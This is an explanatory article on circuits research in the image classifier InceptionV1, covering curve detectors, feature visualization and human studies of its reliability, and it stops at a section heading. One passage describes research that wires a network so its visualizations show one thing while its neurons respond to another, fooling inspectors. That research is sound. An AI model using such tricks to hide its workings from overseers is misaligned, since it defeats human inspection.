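# Circuits in vision neural networks: how groups of connected neurons are found, explained and tested

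## Neurons, weights and circuits in an image classifier

A circuit in an artificial neural network is a small set of neurons, together with the weights that connect them, that a researcher believes carries out an identifiable computation, such as detecting a curve or a dog's head. Circuits research is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. The designers of a network choose its layout, but they don't write the rules it uses to tell a wheel from a plate. Training adjusts the weights, which are millions of numbers, until the outputs are mostly right. Any rules the network uses are contained in those numbers, and circuits research tries to recover them.

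Researchers developed most of the method on a single image classifier, InceptionV1. According to the introduction to a series of articles on the network, published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021, it has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one at a time. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared the starting point to a program full of lines like "is_curve = ???". The missing right-hand sides are in the weights, but a weight can't be interpreted until one knows what the neurons it connects respond to, so researchers study the neurons first.

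### The network

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which was built for that year's ImageNet challenge. Programs in the challenge sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The GoogLeNet entry won, leaving the right category out of its top five guesses on 6.67% of the test images. It averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image; one network with one crop had an error rate of 10.07%. Circuits researchers study a single network of this kind.

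InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output. At each position, a filter produces one number, which is high where the patch underneath matches the filter. The grid of numbers from one filter is a channel. In circuits research, a "neuron" (or "unit") is a whole channel, because every position in the grid uses the same weights. For example, a neuron in a layer with a 28 by 28 grid is one detector applied at 784 positions. Its value at a position is its activation there, and researchers say a neuron fires where its activation is above zero.

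Between some layers the network also does max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the width and height of the grid. Pooling and wider filters both enlarge a neuron's receptive field, which is the patch of the original image that can affect the neuron at one position. The receptive fields in the table below are calculated from the filter sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list.

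| Layer | Operation | Grid | Neurons | Receptive field (pixels) | Some things its neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution | 112×112 | 64 | 7×7 | edges, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 56×56 | 64 | 11×11 | edges, whichever side is darker |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 56×56 | 192 | 19×19 | lines, corners, tiny curves |
| mixed3a | Inception module | 28×28 | 256 | up to 59×59 | curves, small circles, triangles |
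| mixed3b | Inception module | 28×28 | 480 | up to 91×91 | larger curves, spirals, object boundaries |

These five layers hold 1,056 neurons, and most detailed circuit work concerns them. Seven more modules follow, mixed4a to mixed5b, and then a final layer turns 1,024 averaged channels into 1,000 category scores. Researchers name a neuron by layer and number, so 4b:409 is unit 409 of mixed4b.

An Inception module runs four branches in parallel and stacks their outputs. One branch is a 1×1 convolution, one a 3×3, one a 5×5, and one pools before a 1×1 convolution. To save computation, the 3×3 and 5×5 branches first use a 1×1 convolution to reduce the number of input channels. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch reduces 192 input channels to 16 before computing its 32 outputs, which cuts the branch's weights to roughly a tenth. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because the path from one named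 neuron to the next passes through unnamed bottleneck channels.

### What one neuron computes

The activation of neuron *j* at position *x* is

```
a_j(x) = ReLU( b_j + Σ_i Σ_d W(d, i→j) · a_i(x + d) )
```

Here *i* runs over the neurons of the previous layer, and *d* runs over the offsets in the filter, of which there are nine for a 3×3 filter, 25 for a 5×5 and one for a 1×1. W(d, i→j) is the weight from neuron *i*, at offset *d*, to neuron *j*. The bias b_j is a constant that sets how large the weighted sum of inputs must be for the neuron to fire. ReLU, the rectified linear function, is max(z, 0), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If there is a pooling layer between the two layers, a_i is the pooled grid.

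Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so when the earlier neuron fires at the weight's offset, a positive weight makes the later neuron fire more (excitation) and a negative weight makes it fire less (inhibition).

An example shows how this sum can produce a new property. The numbers are invented, but the wiring pattern occurs in conv2d1. Suppose neuron A fires for a horizontal edge with the light side on top, B for the same edge with the dark side on top, and C for a vertical edge. A later neuron has weights of +0.5 from A, +0.5 from B and −0.5 from C, and a bias of −1. An edge that drives A to 6 gives 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2. If light and dark are swapped, B fires at 6 instead and the result is again 2. A vertical edge that drives C to 6 gives −0.5 × 6 − 1 = −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. The later neuron therefore detects horizontal edges regardless of which side is brighter, which neither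 A nor B does alone.

Each neuron in the conv2d2 layer has 576 weights, one for each of 64 upstream neurons at each of nine spatial offsets. Circuits researchers hypothesize that a few large, well-organized groups of these weights account for most of what the neuron does.

### Features, circuits and three claims

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Distill series that March. Its glossary defines the main terms as follows.

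- **Feature:** a scalar function of the input, that is, one number computed from the image. In practice it is a direction, and often just one neuron. Researchers also use the word for the property that the number tracks. A *meaningful* feature genuinely responds to a property one can put into words, such as a floppy ear, though it may do so noisily.
- **Direction:** a linear combination of neurons in one layer, or equivalently a vector in the space of that layer's activations. A single neuron is the simplest case.
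- **Circuit:** a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, and its edges join nodes in adjacent layers and carry the weights between them. In a convolutional layer each edge is a small grid of weights, one for each offset. Between two directions n₁ and n₂ the weight is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the two layers.
- **Family:** a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as curves at different angles.
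- **Upstream** and **downstream:** in an earlier layer, and in a later layer.

Literally defined, a circuit can be any subgraph, even a few neurons chosen at random. A circuit is worth writing about when researchers can also claim that its parts do something recognizable together. Most of the circuits that Olah and colleagues studied had fewer than a dozen features.

The same essay made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

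Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought strong claims were useful even at the risk of such an error, and they offered theirs partly as advice on how to study networks.

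The second claim depends on the first, because if neurons and directions tracked nothing in particular, the weights would only link one unknown to another. Universality is less critical. If it failed, researchers would have to explain one network at a time, which would be less worthwhile but still possible. The essay had only anecdotal evidence for it. The first claim has to cover directions as well as individual neurons because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55, for example, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

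### Where the idea came from

Much of this comes from the neuroscience of vision. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. The cells did not respond to circular spots of light and dark, but when the researchers slid a black dot into the instrument, "the cell went off like a machine gun", according to *The life of the cortical column*. They went on to test bars at different angles and found that a given cell responded most to one particular angle. They also argued that cells at one level of the visual system get their receptive fields from the cells at the level below, as *An adaptable neuromorphic model of orientation selectivity based on floating gate dynamics* explains. Circuits researchers adopted both the experiment, in which they vary one property of the stimulus and measure the response, and the practice of explaining that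 response by the connections between neurons. They have the advantage of being able to read every connection in an artificial network.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined what the neurons in an eight-layer image classifier respond to. They took one activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels to show which parts of the image had produced it. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. One fifth-layer neuron fired for photographs that seemed to have nothing in common, and this method highlighted the grass in their backgrounds.

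Another method generates an image by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise a chosen neuron's activation. Zeiler and Fergus credit this method to Erhan and colleagues in 2009. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made it work well on GoogLeNet. Unlike a collection of photographs, this method can separate what makes a neuron fire from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause.

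These methods describe what a neuron responds to, but not how the network computes the response. Researchers looked at weights mostly in the first layer, where each weight applies to a pixel and the filter can be drawn as a small image. In later layers, the weights apply to other neurons, so they can't be interpreted until someone has worked out what those neurons do. In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights.

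### Shapes or textures?

Researchers disagreed about whether image classifiers contained anything to explain. In the textbook account, convolutional networks assemble edges into parts and parts into objects, but a body of results suggested a cruder process.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that uses only small patches of the image and ignores how they are arranged. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five predictions on ImageNet still included the right category 87.6% of the time.

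Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks and people on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the decisions that matched either cue, people classified by shape in 95.9%. GoogLeNet, the network that circuits researchers later studied, classified by shape in 31.2% and by texture in 68.8%. The bias wasn't inherent to convolution, since a later convolutional network, ResNet-50, rose from 22% shape decisions to 81% after the researchers trained it on images whose original textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings.

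Olah and colleagues cited both papers as part of a sceptical literature, alongside work arguing that uninterpretable features matter more than interpretable ones, or that researchers had misread neurons that seemed clear. They also complained that people lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from a detector of a texture that happens to occur with the object. Neuron 4b:409, for example, fires for photographs of dogs' heads, but Olah asked how one would know that it isn't a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector of some fur found only on heads. Feature visualization produced eyes, snout and fur in a global arrangement, which is evidence against both alternatives.

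Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the conflicting images also carried colour and bits of local shape, and that it filled the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert's group instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people.

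The smoothing left about half of the measured texture in place, so the 80% probably overstates how little the network depends on texture. The 28% from shuffling is harder to dismiss, because a 6 by 6 grid makes squares of about 37 pixels, slightly larger than Brendel and Bethge's patches, and shuffling them should barely affect a network that only counts local patches. Shuffling also adds false edges, and the two studies scored accuracy differently, but the drop suggests that an ordinary network uses arrangement over larger distances than the patch classifier can.

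For circuits this helps less than one might hope. All these experiments measure the decisions of whole networks, and a network could contain perfectly good curve detectors while its final layer leaned mostly on fur. A classifier biased towards shape could equally have neurons that nobody can make sense of. Olah and colleagues therefore proposed to argue about individual neurons and small circuits, where a claim can fail a test: anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The work on a given neuron goes like this:

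1. Choose a neuron.
2. Find out what it responds to.
3. Trace the upstream neurons that feed it, and the weights from each.
4. Propose a causal explanation of how those inputs produce the response.
5. Test the explanation, for example by changing weights or rebuilding the circuit by hand.

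## Choosing a neuron and finding out what it responds to

InceptionV1 has no built-in guide to which neurons are worth studying, so researchers often start by browsing. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows an optimized image for every unit from layer 3a to layer 5b, and a striking image can draw attention to a unit, such as one in 4a whose image resembles bookshelves.

After recognizing one neuron, researchers can often find the rest of its family, which may have a dozen members in different orientations or colours. In 2018 Olah noticed that the curve neurons formed such a family. The Distill researchers later sorted all the neurons of the first five layers into families, although they suspected that only some were real groupings and regarded many as categories of convenience.

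That sorting grew out of a more laborious approach, in which Olah set out to spend at least a little time on every neuron. Studying neurons systematically can reveal features that nobody would have thought to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that fire where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. Researchers found them only because they were working through the early layers in order. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

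The researchers chose curve detectors as a test case because, as Olah and colleagues explained, they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors of ears or faces, which many researchers doubted. Curves are also easy to draw, so a researcher can make as many test images as an experiment needs. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. For experiments that needed a lot of hand work, the researchers concentrated on one of these neurons, 3b:379.

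### What it means to say that a neuron detects curves

It is fairly easy to show that when 3b:379 fires strongly, there is a curve in the image. People who accept this can still disagree about whether the neuron is a curve detector, because the phrase covers several claims. The Distill researchers separated four:

- Causality: the neuron responds to the curve itself, and not to something that tends to appear alongside curves.
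- Generality: it responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: it has no meaningful second function. A neuron that fired equally for curves and for car doors would fail here, however real its response to curves.
- Family: the curve neurons together cover all orientations.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors do detect curves. This section covers the four that use only the neurons' responses to images. The other three depend on the weights. None of the seven is specific to curves, so researchers can adapt them to test other neurons.

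### Feature visualization

Feature visualization reverses ordinary training: the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the image. At each step it calculates how a small change to each pixel of the image *x* would affect the activation *a* of the chosen neuron, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

```
x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x
```

Here η is the step size. The program can maximize the activation at one position or over the whole channel, and *Feature Visualization* used the whole channel for most of its images.

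Without further constraints, this procedure mostly produces noise, because the optimization finds fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly but that don't occur in photographs. Pooling and convolutions that skip positions seem to be part of the cause, since both introduce checkerboard patterns into the derivatives. Researchers therefore use regularization, which pushes the optimization towards natural-looking images. They may penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses the noise but also discourages real edges. They may shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up. They may also use a second model that has learned what photographs look like, which gives the most realistic pictures but makes it impossible for a viewer to tell which parts came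 from the neuron and which from the second model.

A single optimized image can also mislead by showing only one of the things that excite a neuron. For unit 143 of mixed4a, simple optimization produced what looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. *Feature Visualization* then generated several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to fur. Photographs supported this broader reading, including one of a spoon with much the same colour and texture as dog fur.

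The diversity term works by comparing which channels fire together. For each image *m*, the program builds a table *G* with an entry for every pair of channels *i* and *k*, then penalizes pairs of images whose tables are alike:

```
G_ik(m) = Σ over positions p of  a_i(p) · a_k(p)

diversity = − Σ over pairs m ≠ n of  cos( G(m), G(n) )
```

The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same pattern and falls as their patterns diverge, so raising the diversity score makes the images less alike.

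For the curve neurons, every visualization produced curves, even with the diversity term. This is good evidence that these neurons don't respond about equally to two unrelated things. The visualizations also help show that curves cause the neurons to fire. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* argues that the image began as noise, so each pixel changed because the change made the neuron fire more. Even if most curves in photographs appeared inside clocks, the optimization wouldn't draw a clock unless doing so increased the neuron's firing.

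The argument is slightly oversimplified, because regularization and the diversity term also affect the image. *Feature Visualization* notes that the diversity term can make unrelated details appear, including eyes. But neither regularization nor the diversity term explains why a curve appears every time.

Optimizing an image to maximize a neuron's activation doesn't show how the neuron behaves at lower activations. Neuron 3b:379 might fire less and less as images look less like its visualization, or it might also fire weakly for a quite different class of image that optimization never reaches. To find out, researchers have to look at real images, including ones that barely activate it.

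### Dataset examples

Across ImageNet images, 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases. Its average total before the ReLU is about −200, so it is usually well short of firing. When it does fire, it usually fires weakly, and the frequency of activations falls exponentially as their strength increases.

The researchers sampled images along this whole range. The images with the highest activations contain curves like the one in the visualization. Weakly positive ones contain curves that are too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Images near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs, though some contain curves about 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. Curves more than 45 degrees away produce the most negative totals. The response therefore varies systematically with how well the curve matches the one the neuron prefers, which the top few images alone couldn't have shown.

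Things occur together in photographs, a problem that optimized images were meant to avoid. Many of the images that most excite 3b:379 are of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. The activation for an image crop is a single number, which doesn't show which part of the crop was responsible. To check, the researchers used attribution, which measures how much each upstream neuron contributed, and turned the result into a picture, which traced the curved edges. Automatic labelling can lead to the same mistake. A program that matched the neurons of mixed3b to named concepts by correlation labelled unit 372 a cat detector, but on closer inspection the unit appears to respond to whiskers pointing left.

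The researchers also wanted a check that didn't depend on someone who already expected curves. One of them labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images came in equal numbers from successive bands of activation, each 100 units wide, and he sorted them into four classes:

- Curve: an arc at an orientation similar to the visualization, across most of the image's width.
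- Imperfect curve: a similar arc with at least one significant defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in it.
- Unrelated: no curve.
- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the visualization.

The neuron's activation separated the classes cleanly. The labeller had put some images that made the neuron fire in the unrelated class, but attribution showed subtle curves in many of them. He had found faint curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after hundreds of images. The researchers suggested that the neuron was better than a person at finding curves in these cases.

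That may be so, but the correction was applied only to images where the neuron fired. A fairer check would have given the same scrutiny to images where it did not. The attribution pictures also came from neurons in mixed3a, some of which are curve detectors themselves, so one might expect a faintly curved picture even from a misfire.

### Why rare activations can matter

The hand labels raise the question of whether 3b:379's behaviour on a few excellent curves matters, because most of its activations are weak and occur where there is no obvious curve. Strong activations are so rare that they barely show on a plot of how often each activation occurs.

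The researchers' answer was to weight each case by how strongly the neuron fired. The expected value of an activation is its long-run average, and the contribution of each level is the activation multiplied by its probability:

```
E[a] = Σ a · P(a)

share due to curves = Σ a · P(a) · P(curve | a)  /  Σ a · P(a)
```

The following numbers are invented, for a neuron tested on 1,000 images.

| Activation | Images | Labelled as curves | Total activation | Total from curves |
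|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 90 | 9 | 4,500 | 450 |
| 200 | 15 | 9 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| 600 | 5 | 5 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 32 | 10,500 | 5,250 |

This neuron fires for 110 images, of which 23 (21%) are curves. Those curves account for 5,250 of the 10,500 units of activation, or half of what the neuron passes on to later layers. For 3b:379, the researchers found that curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the contribution to expected value. They considered the measure conservative because strong activations may matter more than their size suggests. Max pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest value.

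A more familiar way to score a detector is a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it catches. The researchers declined to give one because recall is sensitive to labelling errors, as the table shows. If an activation of 200 or more counts as an alarm, there are 20 alarms, 14 of them curves, so precision is 70%. Recall is 14 out of 32, or 44%. But nine of those 32 curves come from the 890 images where the neuron was silent, and a labeller who mislabelled one image in a hundred could have produced all nine. Without them, recall rises to 14 out of 23, or 61%. With a real neuron, the silent and nearly silent cases outnumber the strong ones by far more, so small labelling errors would largely determine the recall.

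The labels don't explain the other 45% of the neuron's activation. The researchers attributed this to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. It leaves the purity claim more open to doubt than the other three. The dataset experiments make it unlikely that 3b:379 has a common second function that produces strong activations, but they don't rule out weak responses to many other things.

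### Synthetic stimuli

Clear curves are rare in photographs, and photographs don't come labelled with the radius and angle of their curves. The researchers therefore drew their own curves, as neuroscientists do when they test visual cells with bars and arcs. They varied the orientation and curvature of the drawings and recorded the activation of 3b:379 for each combination. Nothing else changed between drawings, so any change in activation must come from the change in orientation or curvature.

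Simple drawings of arcs drove the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The most effective ones had much the same orientation and curvature as the neuron's visualization. The neuron responded over a wider range of orientations when the arcs were more tightly curved. This makes sense because, for a given length, a tighter arc contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the idea that the neuron responds to curves in general.

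The neuron also responds somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. A straight edge can be seen as a curve with an infinite radius, but this response could also mean that 3b:379 detects any shape with the right orientation. The researchers could not test every shape, so they chose angles as a hard case. An angle excited the neuron when one of its two sides lay along the tangent of the preferred curve, and most when the two sides together came closest to that curve. As the researchers rounded the corner in steps until the angle became an arc, the peak activation rose at each step. This would not be expected of a neuron that responded only to orientation.

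The same experiments showed that a barely perceptible change in the drawing can shift the activation by several standard deviations. These shifts appear as thin wisps on the maps of activation against orientation and curvature. Because the activation peaks at 24 standard deviations, the neuron may still fire after such a shift, but two curves that a person can hardly tell apart may get quite different responses. The researchers called the detectors fragile and saw the same problem in edge detectors as early as conv2d1. They had varied only orientation and curvature, and they expected worse cases among the many ways of changing individual pixels. The generality claim therefore holds for types of curve, but it doesn't guarantee a similar response to every pair of similar images.

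Another limit of synthetic stimuli is that they test only what someone thought to draw. A neuron's second function would go unnoticed if nobody made a drawing for it. The images are also much simpler than photographs, with a single arc on a white background and no clutter.

### Joint tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes. For the curve family, the researchers took dataset images that made one of the neurons fire, rotated them, and plotted the activations of all ten neurons on the same axes. Each neuron's response peaked around its preferred angle. As one neuron's response fell, the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. Together they covered the circle, except for some gaps that detectors of double curves help to fill.

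This is the evidence that the neurons form a family, and it also helps show what causes each one to fire. A rotated photograph of a clock still shows a clock, with the same colours and textures. If 3b:379 stops firing and its neighbour starts, neither the object nor its texture can explain the change. Plotting both neurons' tuning curves together also guards against reading too much into one example, because a coincidence would have to recur in each member of the family at a different angle.

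The researchers repeated the test with synthetic curves in four successive layers and found that curve detectors are more selective in later layers. Curve neurons in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in mixed3b do not.

In mixed4a the tuning curves become harder to interpret. Unit 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. Dataset examples suggest a better description, because the neuron fires for the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. A tilted circle appears in the image as an ellipse, whose edge includes several curves. The researchers therefore preferred to call 4a:406 a detector of tilted circles, but they treated this as a judgement call. Its layer is where the network's features change from abstract shapes to objects, and both descriptions fit some of its behaviour.

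The four tests partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Photographs show how the neuron responds below its maximum activation, where visualization is uninformative, while drawings and rotations address the coincidences that photographs contain. Olah and colleagues wrote that the evidence rules out a second kind of stimulus that is common and strongly activates the neuron, but not a rare one.

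### How reliable is feature visualization?

Researchers have studied few neurons as thoroughly as 3b:379. For most, they look only at a visualization and a set of photographs, a combination that Olah and colleagues considered "quite a strong argument" on its own. Much of the criticism of this method came from researchers at Tübingen, including some who had worked on the patch classifier and the texture study.

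In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether the optimized images help people predict how an InceptionV1 neuron will respond. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that do the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With optimized images, the ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, which the researchers intended as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

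A second experiment, with 23 people, found the same advantage for photographs among experts and laypeople. The team also found no significant difference between neurons hand-picked for their clear visualizations and neurons chosen at random. This is mildly reassuring about picking striking neurons, though with so few participants the team could have missed a modest difference.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because participants were predicting responses to photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that interpretability mainly aims to explain behaviour on natural images. A better objection is that the task rewards people for noticing correlates, while the main argument for feature visualization was that it separates causes from correlates. For example, if a neuron detects curves and most of its top photographs show clocks, a participant can do well by choosing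 whichever new photograph contains a clock.

The group's next study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), addressed this directly. It showed people two copies of one photograph, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the neuron more. Someone who knew which part of the picture caused the response should be able to choose correctly. People were right 68% of the time with optimized images as a guide, 66 to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no guide. The experiment had 323 crowdsourced participants and two experts, so it had a better chance than the earlier one of finding an advantage.

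This result weakens the case for feature visualization more than the 82% against 92% result does, because it concerns the advantage that proponents claimed. It doesn't fully apply to the curve detectors, though, because a 90-pixel square is about as large as the entire receptive field of a neuron in mixed3b. For such neurons, the test measures whether people can tell where in the photograph the pattern lies, and provides little evidence of whether they can distinguish a curve from the things that accompany it. The Distill group seems not to have replied formally, but the two groups were in contact. The acknowledgements of *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* credit comments on the earlier paper, including some from Olah, with stimulating the new work.

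#### Networks that fool the method

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a visualization could be completely wrong. They built a small circuit that makes a neuron respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization shows a doughnut. It takes an existing feather unit F and doughnut unit D, and adds a classifier E, trained to output 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from the optimization process. With a very large constant *k*, the wiring amounts to this:

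```
B = ReLU( D − k·E )
C = ReLU( F − k·(1 − E) )
A = B + C
```

For a photograph, E is 1, so the large negative term shuts off B and the output A equals F. During optimization, E is 0, so C shuts off instead and A equals D. The researchers used this circuit to rearrange the visualizations of the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay inactive on natural images but respond to the much higher activations that optimization reaches. With it, the researchers made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same visualization without reducing its accuracy.

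Nobody has suggested that training produces such tricks by accident. The demonstration matters for an outside inspector who must rely on visualizations of a network that someone else could have altered. For an ordinary network, it raises the question of whether optimized images and photographs also activate different neurons that lead to the same output.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the unmodified InceptionV1. They took visualizations of the output neurons, whose correct meaning is known because each stands for one category, and compared the activations they produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs. A score of 1 means that a visualization's activations are as similar to those of photographs from its category as those photographs' activations are to each other. A score of 0 means that they are no more similar than those of photographs from a different category.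 Scores stayed around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, the activations for photographs of cats were no more similar to those for a visualization of a cat than to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. The researchers concluded that feature visualization doesn't explain how the network processes natural images.

This is strong evidence for output neurons. It is less clear what it means for 3b:379, which has only four layers before it and whose visualization contains the same kind of curve as its top photographs. The check could be run on curve detectors by comparing which mixed3a neurons respond to the visualization and which respond to photographed curves. The attribution experiments come close to this, since they show that early curve-related features also drive the neuron on real images.

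Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what can be learned from the images that give a neuron its highest and lowest activation. Someone who knows these two images and their activation values can guess the midpoint for any image's activation and never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any function there is another with the same two extreme images and values that behaves very differently elsewhere.

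This standard is so demanding that even a weighted sum of several pixels fails it, because the image that maximizes the sum reveals only whether each weight is positive or negative. Most researchers would still be glad to know that much. But the theorem shows precisely why a visualization needs support from tests on other inputs, such as those with graded photographs and synthetic curves. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommended using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining it with other evidence such as dataset examples, though they warned that people can manipulate those too.

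#### Newer methods and a flaw in the test

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to improve the images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an occlusion test of MACO, a newer visualization method, with 174 participants. The choice of visualization method significantly affected how often people picked the right image, which suggests that the weak 2021 result doesn't apply to all optimized images. But the neurons tested came from the output layer, where each one stands for a named category.

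*VITAL* (2025) introduced a method that makes the statistics of optimized images closer to those of real ones. In a study of 58 people, its images had a median similarity score more than 0.2 above those of competing methods, including MACO for neurons inside the network. In one task, participants judged how well an optimized image matched photographs that activate the same neuron. An image that looks more like a photograph should score well on this task whether or not it isolates what causes the neuron to activate, so the gain in clarity may bring back some of the correlates that earlier researchers tried to remove.

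The same tension appears in methods that use image generators. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that optimizing a text prompt for a generator loses information, because a prompt may describe an output category well but not the preferred pattern of an inner neuron. It proposes guiding the image itself instead. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) addresses a different weakness. Its method explores, without using derivatives, which changes to an image leave a neuron's response largely unchanged, so it gives some information about responses around a maximum as well as at the maximum. Both are attempts to automate what the curve researchers did with photographs and drawings, but neither replaces a test designed to refute a particular description.

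The human experiments had a problem too, because people could beat chance without seeing what strongly activates a neuron. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the choice between two photographs but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each neuron's range, which carry almost no information about the neuron. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, apparently because the weakly activating examples let them rule out the wrong answer. Correcting for this reversed the order of the two networks in an earlier comparison.

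This makes the 82% that Borowski and colleagues reported harder to interpret, since their main experiment used the same kind of weakly activating examples. Their control group scored near chance, but it saw no reference images, so it couldn't have revealed the shortcut. Photographs probably still help more than optimized images, because when participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 73% with photographs and about 65% with optimized images.

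Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two harder tasks, which were to click on the place in a new photograph where a feature should fire and to describe the feature in words. They collected 13,400 usable responses from 377 people about six more recent networks, and tested combinations of neurons instead of single ones. The participants saw an optimized image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature fired. They were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, but they scored lowest at locating those features and agreed least when describing them. Researchers spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons in the Distill catalogue of early layers, and their sense of having recognized something is a large part of the evidence for what those neurons respond to.

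## Tracing the neuron back through its weights

The weights that lead into a neuron are evidence about what it detects, and this evidence doesn't depend on choosing the right test images. If 3b:379 detects curves, its inputs must be able to produce a response to curves. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Distill group looked for explanations of such responses in the weights. It compares their work with that of neuroscientists who map a brain's wiring. A network's weights show whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly, while a wiring map doesn't. Yet as far as Voss and colleagues knew, nobody before the circuits project had found meaningful algorithms in the weights between a network's inner layers.

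They suggested that three obstacles had put people off. One is the need to understand the neurons at both ends of a weight first. Neurons that matter to each other may lie more than one layer apart. And there are far too many weights for anyone to look at them all. The group's tracing procedure tries to get around these obstacles:

1. Collect the weights from every neuron in the previous layer to the target neuron.
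2. Rank the upstream neurons by the overall size of their weights.
3. Replace the index numbers of the top-ranked neurons with their feature visualizations.
4. Read each upstream neuron's weights as a map of where its feature excites the target and where it inhibits it.
5. Treat the important upstream neurons as new targets and repeat, one layer down.
6. Look at the next layer up to see which neurons use the original target, and whether that use fits its supposed function.

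Rohin Shah, who summarized the Distill articles for the Alignment Newsletter, considered steps 3 and 4 the core operation and the group's other displays variations on it. He found it "a bit shocking" how much naming neurons by their visualizations helped.

### Ranking the inputs and reading the maps

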